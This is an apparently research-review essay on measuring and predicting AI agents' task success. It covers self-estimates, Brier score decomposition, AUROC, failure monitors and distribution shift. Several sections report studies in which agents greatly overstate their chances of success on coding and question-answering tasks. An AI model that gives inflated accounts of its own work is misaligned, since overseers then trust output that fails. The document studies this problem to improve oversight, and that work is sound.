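*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports success estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote the code, and a second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made its first estimate before the work began, when it could read the repository but not run or change anything. It estimated again after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and once more after seeing the finished code.

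| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | Final estimate | AUROC before starting | AUROC of final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The difference between 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex thus comes from reviewing finished work. Estimates made beforehand could be even further off, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 99%. The earlier estimates ranked tasks slightly better than the final ones for all three models, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

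As the work went on, confidence fell by about the same amount in successful and unsuccessful runs, so the drop was not a useful warning sign. By the 75% mark, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate, and its estimates still barely distinguished successes from failures.

Barkan and colleagues saw a different pattern when they asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a limit of 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve and slowly on those they would fail, so their ranking of tasks improved at first and then got worse. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

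The difference may come from who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the working agent judged its own progress, while in the other experiment a separate agent read the record of the work. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Estimates tend to become more informative near the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on long web searches with three ways of asking for its confidence. In all three, confidence predicted the outcome only weakly until shortly before the agent finished.

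Outside monitors have the same difficulty early in a run. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, they scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at ranking successful and failed runs of the same task. Stopping bad runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Training the agent to state its confidence has a similar limit. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent more readily learned to recognise which tasks it would fail than which attempts would fail.

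How closely confidence matches accuracy varies among the more recent frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents and found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident in its answers but right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy, but it became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Developers therefore can't correct one model's estimates with a figure measured on another.

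### Choosing a competence model

The table compares these options with a model that learns from the text of practised goals, like the one in MAGELLAN.

| Competence model | Data needed | Cost per prediction | Goals never attempted | Likely error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running counts | The agent's attempts at that goal | Almost none | Default value only | Too high or too low, depending on the default |
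| Model of the goal's text | The agent's recent practice | One pass through a small language model | Yes | Too high where practice doesn't carry over |
| Activation probe | Many attempts by the same model | Reading the goal once | Yes, if similar to the training questions | Direction not established |
| Item-response model with task features | Many agents' results on many tasks | A few requests to a language model | Yes, but weak on new benchmarks | Too high on unusually hard goals, too low on unusually easy ones |
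| The agent's own estimate | None | One request, or a short look at the task | Yes | Usually too high |

The expected error for item-response models follows from the regression, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the average difficulty.

If the only purpose is to choose what an agent practises next, it is hard to do better than running counts, because training produces the data anyway. Counts are a poor choice when there are so many goals that the agent rarely meets the same one twice. A text-based model or a probe can then use results from similar goals. Probes need the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

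An item-response model suits someone choosing among existing agents, since public leaderboards already contain many of the necessary results. Someone with a single unusual task and no records may have nothing better than the agent's own estimate of its success. Asking the agent to look for bugs before it gives an estimate can reduce overconfidence in finished work, but in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* this raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by nearly the same amount. Adjusting the ordinary estimates to match known outcomes corrected their level better and avoided the extra cost.

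The accuracy of such an adjustment depends on the outcomes used to make it. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of success at 97% on both practised and held-out goals, but succeeds in 95% of episodes with practised goals and 60% with held-out ones. An adjustment based on practised goals would lower the estimates by 2 points, leaving those for held-out goals 35 points too high.

Trained predictors have the same problem if their data come only from practice. An investigator with 40 held-out goals could run the agent on 20 of them, use those outcomes to train or adjust the competence model, and then test its predictions on the other 20. The agent must not train on either half. This halves the test set, but the competence model gets examples of the failures it needs to predict.

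## Scoring a competence model

Testing a competence model on held-out goals gives a predicted probability of success for each goal and a record of which episodes succeeded. Investigators usually compare the two using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the model predicts 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 for a success and 0.49 for a failure.

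Squaring the differences prevents an exaggerated prediction from scoring better than an accurate one. Suppose the agent's true success rate on a goal is 70%. A prediction of 0.7 has an average squared difference of 0.21, and a prediction of 1.0 has 0.30, so the accurate prediction scores better. With absolute differences, the accurate prediction would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the exaggerated one would score better. A score is called proper if no prediction can beat the true rate on average. Log loss, the cross-entropy that MAGELLAN's competence model minimises in training, is also proper.

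### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score mixes three sources of error. Separating them takes four quantities:

- S is the model's prediction for a goal.
- Y is the outcome of an episode, 1 or 0.
- Q is the agent's true success rate on that goal, in other words its competence.
- C is the agent's average success rate over all the goals that receive the same prediction. If the model predicts 0.7 for 50 goals, C is the average of Q over those 50.

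For a single goal, write S − Y as (S − Q) + (Q − Y) and square it:

(S − Y)² = (S − Q)² + 2(S − Q)(Q − Y) + (Q − Y)²

Over many episodes of the goal, S and Q stay fixed while Y averages Q, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages Q(1 − Q), which is the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability Q. Averaging over goals gives

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The same trick works again on S − Q, written as (S − C) + (C − Q). Among goals with the same prediction, S and C are fixed and Q averages C, so the middle term vanishes once more:

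E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

We call the three parts calibration error, lost detail and chance. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this identity as a special case of a rule that holds for every proper score. Lost detail is usually called grouping loss, because it arises when a model groups unlike cases under one prediction. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the separation of calibration error from the rest of the Brier score to 1963, and grouping loss to a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach.

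Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the goals in a category and has a 40% chance on each of the others. The competence model predicts a 70% chance of success on every goal in the category.

- Calibration error is 0, because the agent's average over these goals is exactly 0.7.
- Lost detail is 0.09, because every goal's true rate is 0.3 away from 0.7.
- Chance is 0 on the mastered goals and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on the others, which averages 0.12.

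The Brier score is therefore 0.21. The model would pass any test of calibration, yet the agent fails 60% of the time on half the goals, and the predictions don't distinguish that half from the other. A calibrated model can therefore fail to reveal partial mastery. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence, gives the same warning about expected calibration error, a common measure that sorts predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with its success rate. A model that always predicts its own average accuracy looks well calibrated on this measure, but its predictions don't identify which answers are wrong.

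Recalibration, which replaces each prediction with a corrected value, can remove only the calibration error. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is right 80% of the time, and all its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 reduces the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all lost detail, because anyone who knew which questions involved converting between minutes and hours could predict every error. Reducing it requires information that the confidence score doesn't contain.

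Part of a Brier score is due to chance, which depends on the agent and the goals, so no competence model can reduce it. As Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond Calibration*, a Brier score of 0.15 could come from nearly perfect probabilities or from poor ones, depending on how much of it is due to chance. Brier scores for different agents are hard to compare for the same reason. In Little-Zoo, the agent always failed on carnivore goals, so chance added nothing to the score and a default prediction of zero got a perfect score.

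### Why lost detail is hard to measure

A model that predicts a 0.6 chance of success on every goal gets an expected Brier score of 0.24 for both the erratic agent, which has a 60% chance on each goal, and the selective agent, which has mastered 60% of the goals and fails the rest. For the erratic agent, the error comes entirely from chance in the outcomes, while for the selective agent it comes entirely from the model not distinguishing the goals the agent has mastered from those it hasn't.

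Lost detail and chance always add up to the average of C(1 − C). One episode per goal is enough to estimate that sum but not to separate its two parts, because a single success is possible at any value of Q above zero.

Repeated episodes solve this problem. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) deals with a similar problem in medicine, where experts often disagree about what an image shows. Its data included more than 90,000 images of blood cells, each labelled by several technologists (between five and six on average). Several labels for one image are like several episodes on one goal.

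A simple estimate of E[(S − Q)²] puts the measured success rate p̂ in place of Q. It comes out too high, because luck moves p̂ away from Q even if the predictions are perfect. Mimori and colleagues subtract the expected effect of luck. In the two-outcome case, with n episodes on each goal, their estimate is

E[(S − Q)²] ≈ mean of (S − p̂)² − mean of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects the variance between goals. In the example where the model always predicts 0.7, the true value is 0.09, and the two estimates average as follows.

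| Episodes per goal | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.09 |

Two episodes per goal are enough to make the estimate right on average, but it will still be noisy if there are few goals. The investigator can measure this noise by randomly resampling the goals many times, keeping each goal's episodes together, and recalculating the estimate each time. Dey and colleagues similarly treat answers to the same prompt as a cluster because such answers often share mistakes.

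The estimate combines calibration error and lost detail, so the investigator has to separate them. If every goal has the same prediction, the calibration error is the squared difference between that prediction and the overall success rate, and the rest is lost detail. Most models give nearly every goal a slightly different prediction, so the investigator has to sort the predictions into bins. Wide bins distort the result. If a model correctly predicts 0.5 for some goals and 1.0 for others, and one bin covers both, the difference looks like lost detail of about 0.06 even though the model captured it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning never lowers the measured lost detail, and they subtract an estimate of the excess.

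Another option is to fit a recalibration on one set of outcomes and apply it to another. Berta and colleagues use the resulting drop in the score to estimate calibration error. The rest of the score comes from lost detail and chance. They also found that calibration error and this remainder reach their lowest values at different points in training. They advise stopping training when the recalibrated score is best and then recalibrating, which would also apply to a competence model.

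When repeating episodes is too expensive, the investigator can put a lower bound on lost detail. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the cases that received the same prediction, split them by a feature and compare the success rates of the parts. Suppose the agent in the example has mastered 80% of the goals with short instructions and 20% of those with long ones. Its success rates would be 88% and 52%, each 18 points from 70%, which gives a lower bound of about 0.03 when the true value is 0.09. A feature that better separated the mastered goals from the rest would raise the bound. Searching through many features will turn up some differences by chance, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose the split on one half of the data and compare success rates on the other.

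Their results suggest that this check matters most for held-out goals. They tested BART, a 2019 language model fine-tuned to recognise five question topics, on those topics and on five new ones. They detected lost detail on the new topics, both before and after recalibration, but none on the familiar ones. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with substantial lost detail on paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects and little or none on ordinary photographs. These were old models classifying single inputs, so the result may not carry over to competence models for agents. But it does mean that finding no lost detail on practised goals is weak evidence that there is none on held-out ones.

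### Ranking between tasks and within them

AUROC compares successes with failures in pairs, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction leaves it unchanged. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) show that, for agents that answer questions, serve customers and shop, recalibrating the probabilities could change a proper score substantially while hardly changing the ranking scores. Ignoring calibration is a serious flaw in a score when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to hand a task to a person whenever the chance of success drops below 50%.

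An AUROC also depends on which successes are compared with which failures. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues explain this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved one of them nine times and the other once. Consider a predictor that knows these two rates and nothing about any particular run. The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs:

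- In 81 pairs, a success on the easy task meets a failure on the hard one, and the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair, a success on the hard task meets the failure on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them wrongly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are of the same task, so the predictions tie and each pair counts as half.

The overall AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within each task it is exactly 0.50, because all ten runs get the same prediction.

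About 18% of the pairs compare runs of the same task when there are two tasks, and almost none do when there are hundreds. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues examined four collections of repeated runs, three from software engineering and one, LiveClawBench, covering ten domains. In every collection, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared runs from different tasks or different models. The table compares a predictor that uses only how often a given model fails a given task with predictors that use the early part of each run.

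| Source of runs | Models | Tasks | Runs | Failure rate only, overall | Early run, overall | Early run, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 0.985 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,000 | – | – | 0.51 |

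The 0.985 is a median over the 17 models, and the last row comes from probes of the models' activations. Within a task, the predictor that uses only failure rates scores 0.500 in every collection.

A competence model should have an AUROC of 0.50 within a goal, because it predicts the agent's success rate on that goal and so should give every episode of it the same number. A high overall AUROC therefore does not show that a monitor can spot a failing run.

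A competence model can score well by distinguishing categories of tasks, even if it can't distinguish the tasks within a category. Krsteski and Meyer gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark and still obtained an AUROC of 0.806, although these averages can't rank two tasks from the same benchmark. Giving all tasks the same difficulty yielded 0.715, because their data included many agents and the stronger ones succeed more often. To test whether a competence model detects partial mastery, the investigator should calculate AUROC for one agent and one category at a time.

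### Whether to stop a run early

Monitoring a run gives some information about whether it will fail, but mostly late in the run. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Two monitors built by other researchers did no better early on: one scored 0.51 after one turn, and the other scored 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. Weaker models' failures were easier to predict. On LiveClawBench, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest, although these models also differ in ways other than strength.

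The time at which a monitor makes its prediction can also leak information about the outcome. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through each run requires knowing the run's final length, which is related to failure. One monitor scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn, when it had seen about as much of the run. *Last Step Matters* measures progress in tenths of the finished run, so its scores before the end may be somewhat too high. Correcting them would strengthen its conclusion that early confidence is uninformative. Its average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence at the final step doesn't have this problem, but it compares runs of different tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in task difficulty.

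EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues then tested whether acting on the predictions helped solve more tasks. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks each strategy solved. With 2 million tokens, working through the tasks in rotation solved 53 of 500. Starting with the tasks that another model had found easy, relative to the tokens they required, solved 167, close to the 173 possible with full knowledge of the success rates.

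Stopping unpromising runs did not help. Adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. In simulations with monitors of known accuracy, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 of real monitors. The threshold is probably this high partly because choosing tasks well already avoids most failures, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms would stop runs that were going to succeed.

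The thresholds depend on the tasks and the budget. In the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. The replay also gave each task's average token use to every strategy that took token use into account. A developer wouldn't know that average for new tasks.

### An agent trained to state its confidence

Hathidara tried to train the missing ability into the agent itself. At every step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote its next action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. The agent attempted each training task six times, and a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² favoured stated confidence (c) close to the eventual outcome (Y). This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the agent earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent in ALFWorld,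 using variations on this reward.

A confidence statement can rank well for three reasons: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the episode may be near its end. In this experiment, failed episodes lasted roughly four times as long as successful ones, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. A predictor that only counted steps beat the agent's stated confidence over whole episodes. Hathidara separated these explanations by restricting the comparisons.

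| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Before training, first three steps | After training, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | Difficulty, progress, position | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Averages for whole tasks | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | Progress, position | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

A fourth comparison, between attempts at the same task at the same step, leaves only progress. It showed no significant change.

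Training taught the agent about task difficulty. Its confidence before any feedback from the environment became better at separating successes from failures, with the AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. At that point, its confidence was still no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. The evidence on attempts is thin because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before training and again after it. The gain between tasks was significant for only one of the four versions.

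In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, a version of the agent got better at telling its attempts apart. The AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode. So the limit found in ALFWorld may not hold in every environment.

The Brier scores from this experiment look much better than the rankings, and the three-part split explains why. Over all steps in ALFWorld, training lowered the score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, so a constant prediction of 0.057 would have scored 0.057 × 0.943, or 0.054. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20%, a constant prediction would have scored 0.161, compared with 0.229 for the untrained agent and 0.137 to 0.157 for the trained ones. Roughly three quarters or more of that improvement could have come from learning the average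 success rate. Investigators should always report the score of the best constant prediction next to the model's own.

The agent still learned something useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Matching the score to the decision

In the category discussed earlier, the agent always succeeds on half the goals and 40% of the time on the rest. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $2, a goal is worth attempting when its success rate is above two thirds. The table compares four competence models, each used to decide which goals the agent attempts.

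| Prediction for mastered goals | Prediction for other goals | Calibration error | Lost detail | Brier score | AUROC | Earnings per goal offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.50 | $0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 | $0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.86 | $0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.86 | $0.10 |

The model that predicts 0.80 and 0.60 is miscalibrated but leads to perfect decisions, because its predictions fall on the correct sides of the two-thirds threshold. The model that predicts 0.95 and 0.75 ranks the goals just as well. It has a better Brier score than the constant model but earns no more, because the developer would still accept every goal. Dey and colleagues also found that a lower squared error didn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to review. Even perfect predictions reach an AUROC of only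 0.86 here, because the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same goal.

If the payoffs are known, the investigator should calculate the earnings. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remaining cases by whether the threshold is known in advance and whether each decision stands alone or competes for a limited number of places. It shows that the Brier score equals the average loss from bad decisions when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the score suits a developer who doesn't yet know how bad failures will be. If the threshold will certainly lie between, say, 0.5 and 0.9, a version of the score that averages over only that range is better. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

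| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Accept or decline each task, payoffs known | Earnings at the resulting threshold |
| Accept or decline each task, payoffs uncertain | Brier score or log loss, over plausible thresholds |
| Pick a fixed number of tasks | Success rate among the tasks picked |
| Pick the most promising tasks, number uncertain | AUROC between tasks |
| Stop a run in progress | AUROC within tasks at a fixed step, then tasks solved per token |
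| Find out whether a model misses partial mastery | Lost detail, estimated from repeated episodes |

Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy and AUROC were the most common metrics, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score. Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which they rarely are when a failing agent can do damage.

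None of the scores in the table shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates the agent. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on every goal, constant predictions of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same Brier score, but only the prediction of 0.9 would lead a developer to trust the agent too much. An investigator who suspects that a model overestimates an agent on held-out goals should also report the average prediction minus the average success rate.

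## Separating the model's error from the agent's failure to generalise

A competence model that overestimates an agent by 30 points on held-out goals may have been just as wrong about the goals the agent practised, or it may have been right about those and failed to predict a drop on the new ones. An investigator can tell these cases apart by comparing average predicted success with average actual success on each set of goals, as long as all four averages describe the same agent at the same moment.

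### Four averages and one equation

The investigator first stops all training and saves the agent's weights and the competence model at that point. Keeping the harness and step limit fixed, the investigator then draws practised and held-out goals at random from one category and runs new episodes on both sets. Training records can't replace the new episodes on practised goals, because those records come from earlier versions of the agent. If a method like MAGELLAN chose the goals, the records also over-represent goals on which the agent's performance was changing fast.

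This gives an average predicted success rate and an average actual success rate for each set. Three differences between these averages matter:

- The practised error is predicted minus actual success on practised goals.
- The generalisation gap is actual success on practised goals minus actual success on held-out goals.
- The prediction shift is predicted success on held-out goals minus predicted success on practised goals.

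Their sum is the competence model's error on held-out goals, again predicted minus actual:

held-out error = practised error + generalisation gap + prediction shift

The two practised averages cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The calculation below uses invented figures.

| Goals | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
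| Held-out | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

0.30 = −0.03 + 0.35 − 0.02

The competence model slightly underestimated the agent on practised goals. On held-out goals the agent's success fell by 35 points, while the model's predictions fell by only 2.

The equation is arithmetic and would work for any four numbers, so it can't show that the agent's failure to generalise caused the error. A perfect competence model for the same agent would have no error despite the same drop: 0 = 0 + 0.35 − 0.35. The calculation shows only that the error lies in a drop that the predictions didn't follow. Finding out why takes further tests.

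The averages have to use signed errors, because absolute errors don't add up in this way. If a model overestimates half the goals by 30 points and underestimates the other half by 30 points, its average error is zero but its average absolute error is 30 points.

These estimates also need enough goals. For the selective agent described earlier, which always reaches 12 of 20 held-out goals and never the other 8, the standard error was 11 points. If that agent also always reaches 19 of 20 practised goals and never the last, its gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so if the measured gap is 35 points, the true gap could plausibly be 15 or 55. Good luck on the practised goals also raises the measured gap and lowers the measured practised error by the same amount, so the investigator should resample whole goals and recalculate all parts of the equation together.

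Outsiders can rarely do any of this for a frontier agent, because developers don't usually publish the full list of tasks the agent was trained on. The developer can do it with a saved copy of each model.

### Is the competence model out of date?

Staleness can contribute to both the practised error and the prediction shift, because the competence model learned from outcomes that earlier versions of the agent produced. To measure it, the investigator keeps the agent frozen, collects new outcomes on practised goals and retrains the competence model on those alone. The change in the model's predictions is the effect of staleness. The new training set should have the same number of outcomes and mix of goals as the old one, or the change will also reflect those differences.

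When an agent is improving, staleness makes predictions too low, because the old outcomes came from a weaker agent. Suppose retraining raises the predictions in the example from 0.92 to 0.95 on practised goals and from 0.90 to 0.93 on held-out ones. The error on practised goals disappears, but the error on held-out goals grows from 0.30 to 0.33, because staleness had been offsetting part of the overestimate. Staleness can cause an overestimate only where the agent has got worse, for instance by forgetting a skill.

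The effect can be large. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO and compared several ways of estimating how often it would fail each question. As a reference, they measured the current model's failure rate over a group of attempts, apparently eight per question. Two such measurements of the same model differed by about 0.17 on average from chance alone. Every existing estimator was off by more than 0.25, and the errors began to grow after about 40 training steps.

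Only part of that error comes from staleness. One estimator had the model judge each question's difficulty, and another inferred difficulty from how uncertain the model's output was. Either could be wrong even if the model never changed. The estimator that reused the failure rate from the model's last visit to the question isolates staleness best, because it can be wrong only through chance or because the model has changed since. If those two errors are independent, their squares roughly add, which leaves √(0.25² − 0.17²), or about 0.18, for the change in the model. Each of these questions needed only a single answer, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in agents.

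Fresh episodes are expensive, and Zhou and colleagues avoid most of them by reweighting old ones. For each stored attempt, they calculate how probable the current model makes it compared with the version that produced it, and use this ratio as the attempt's weight:

estimated success rate = sum of the weights of successful attempts / sum of all weights

Suppose an older version of the model succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts. The current version is three times as likely to produce each of the successful attempts and half as likely to produce each of the failed ones. Weighting the attempts by these ratios gives an estimated success rate of (2 × 3)/(2 × 3 + 6 × 0.5), or 0.67, compared with 0.25 unweighted. In the reported tests, this estimate tracked the current model's success rate about as well as measuring that rate again did.

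The method should work for agents too, because the environment responds to a given action the same way for either version of the agent, so its responses cancel out of the ratio. The estimate is less reliable for long episodes, though, because the ratios for each action multiply. If the current agent is 10% more likely to take each of 15 actions, the ratio for the whole episode is 1.1<sup>15</sup>, or about 4, and a few episodes with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Even in the short example above, the eight weighted attempts carry only about as much information as four fresh ones. Zhou and colleagues cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old record.

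Reweighting can't measure the agent on held-out goals, because it needs past attempts at those goals and there are none. For questions without a record, Zhou and colleagues use failure rates from a small set of reference questions, giving more weight to those with similar text. This assumes that the model does equally well on questions with similar text, which is what someone studying generalisation wants to check.

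### Could the competence model have predicted the drop?

Training the competence model on half of the held-out goals and testing it on the other half, as suggested earlier, also shows whether the model could have learned the difference. The agent stays frozen throughout.

The table continues the invented example, in which the agent's true success rates are 0.95 and 0.60. The last two rows assume equal numbers of practised and held-out outcomes in the training data.

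| Training data for the competence model | What the model reads | Predicted, practised | Predicted, held-out | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old practised outcomes | Full text of the goal | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Fresh practised outcomes | Full text of the goal | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Fresh practised and held-out outcomes | Full text of the goal | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Fresh practised and held-out outcomes | Category name only | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

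In the third row, the text contained enough information to predict the drop, and the model only needed examples. In the last row, the input is the same for every goal in the category, so the model can do no better than predict the overall average. Its held-out error falls from 0.33 to 0.18, but it now underestimates the agent on practised goals by 17 points. The investigator therefore has to check that the predictions for practised goals have not changed.

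If a model uses only the category name, the remedy, according to Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, is to give it more informative inputs or change how it represents them. Neither more data nor recalibration will help such a model.

They also point out that how much of the outcome looks like chance depends on the competence model's inputs. An investigator should therefore check whether those inputs include what distinguishes the goals before concluding that failures are random.

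A third possible result is that the model fits the held-out outcomes it trained on but still gets the remaining held-out goals wrong. It may have memorised the goals it trained on, or there may have been too few of them. Repeating the test with 5, 10 and 20 held-out goals in the training data helps distinguish these explanations. If the error on the remaining goals keeps shrinking, the model probably needs more examples, but if it stays level, the problem is more likely the inputs or how the model represents them.

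### Do the two sets contain the same mix of goals?

The agent's own 35-point gap can also have more than one source. The agent may do worse on held-out goals than on practised goals of the same kind. Or the held-out set may contain more of the kinds of goal that are hard for the agent in both sets, in which case part of the gap has little to do with practice.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating these sources when a predictive model does worse on new data. The method compares the model's performance on the old and new data after reweighting both to the same mix of cases, which favours kinds of case common in both. If a kind makes up a share p of the old data and q of the new, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q).

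Suppose the goals in the example differ in how many objects the scene contains.

| Scene | Share of practised goals | Share of held-out goals | Success, practised | Success, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few objects | 90% | 30% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Many objects | 10% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The formula gives a shared mix of 72% scenes with few objects and 28% with many. On that mix, the agent would succeed in 89.6% of episodes with practised goals and 76.8% with held-out ones. The gap then splits like this:

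- Moving from the practised mix to the shared mix lowers success from 95% to 89.6%, or 5.4 points.
- Moving from practised to held-out goals within the shared mix lowers it to 76.8%, or 12.8 points.
- Moving from the shared mix to the held-out mix lowers it to 60%, or 16.8 points.

About 22 of the 35 points come from the larger share of crowded scenes, and about 13 from worse results on comparable goals. These figures depend somewhat on the mix chosen for the comparison. The drop on comparable goals would be 11 points with the practised mix and 17 with the held-out mix. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions didn't change much with the choice.

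Real goals differ in many ways at once, so the method trains a classifier to predict from a goal's features whether it was practised or held out. Goals that resemble those in the other set get a large weight, and goals that the classifier correctly places with confidence get little. If it can place every goal with certainty, the sets don't overlap on those features and a like-for-like comparison is impossible. This would happen if the experimenter held out every scene with a lion and gave the classifier the names of the animals. Coarser features, such as the number of objects or the length of the shortest solution, would still allow a comparison.

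Goals that match on the recorded features may differ in something nobody recorded. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a model trained in West Virginia predicted employment correctly for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. Much of the drop appeared among people whose recorded features were similar in the two states. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and Maryland's population is better educated. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia, was correct for 70% of people in Maryland. In the Little-Zoo-style example above, the 13 points could likewise come from the order in which the text lists the objects.

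When the mix of cases is the cause, the remedy depends on whether the training data contained any of the hard cases. Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population. Adding data from all ages raised this to 73%. When the training data included older people, but few of them, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

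Cai and colleagues studied ordinary classifiers and measured performance on the old population using people the model had not trained on, which kept memorisation out of the comparison. An agent, however, has trained on its practised goals, so the drop on comparable goals includes any benefit from having memorised them. Testing the agent on other goals from the same mix that it never practised would show how large that benefit is.

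### The 30-point error in Little-Zoo

On unseen carnivore goals in Little-Zoo, the competence model overestimated its agents by 30 points, and the estimator with expert groups overestimated its agents by 28. Gaven and colleagues attribute both errors to the agents' imperfect generalisation.

For the expert groups, the equation supports their explanation. The expert-group estimator keeps up to 100 recent outcomes for each group and makes one prediction for the whole group, so its prediction shift is zero. Its held-out error therefore equals its practised error plus the gap. If those outcomes described the current agents well, the practised error was small, and the gap must have been close to 28 points.

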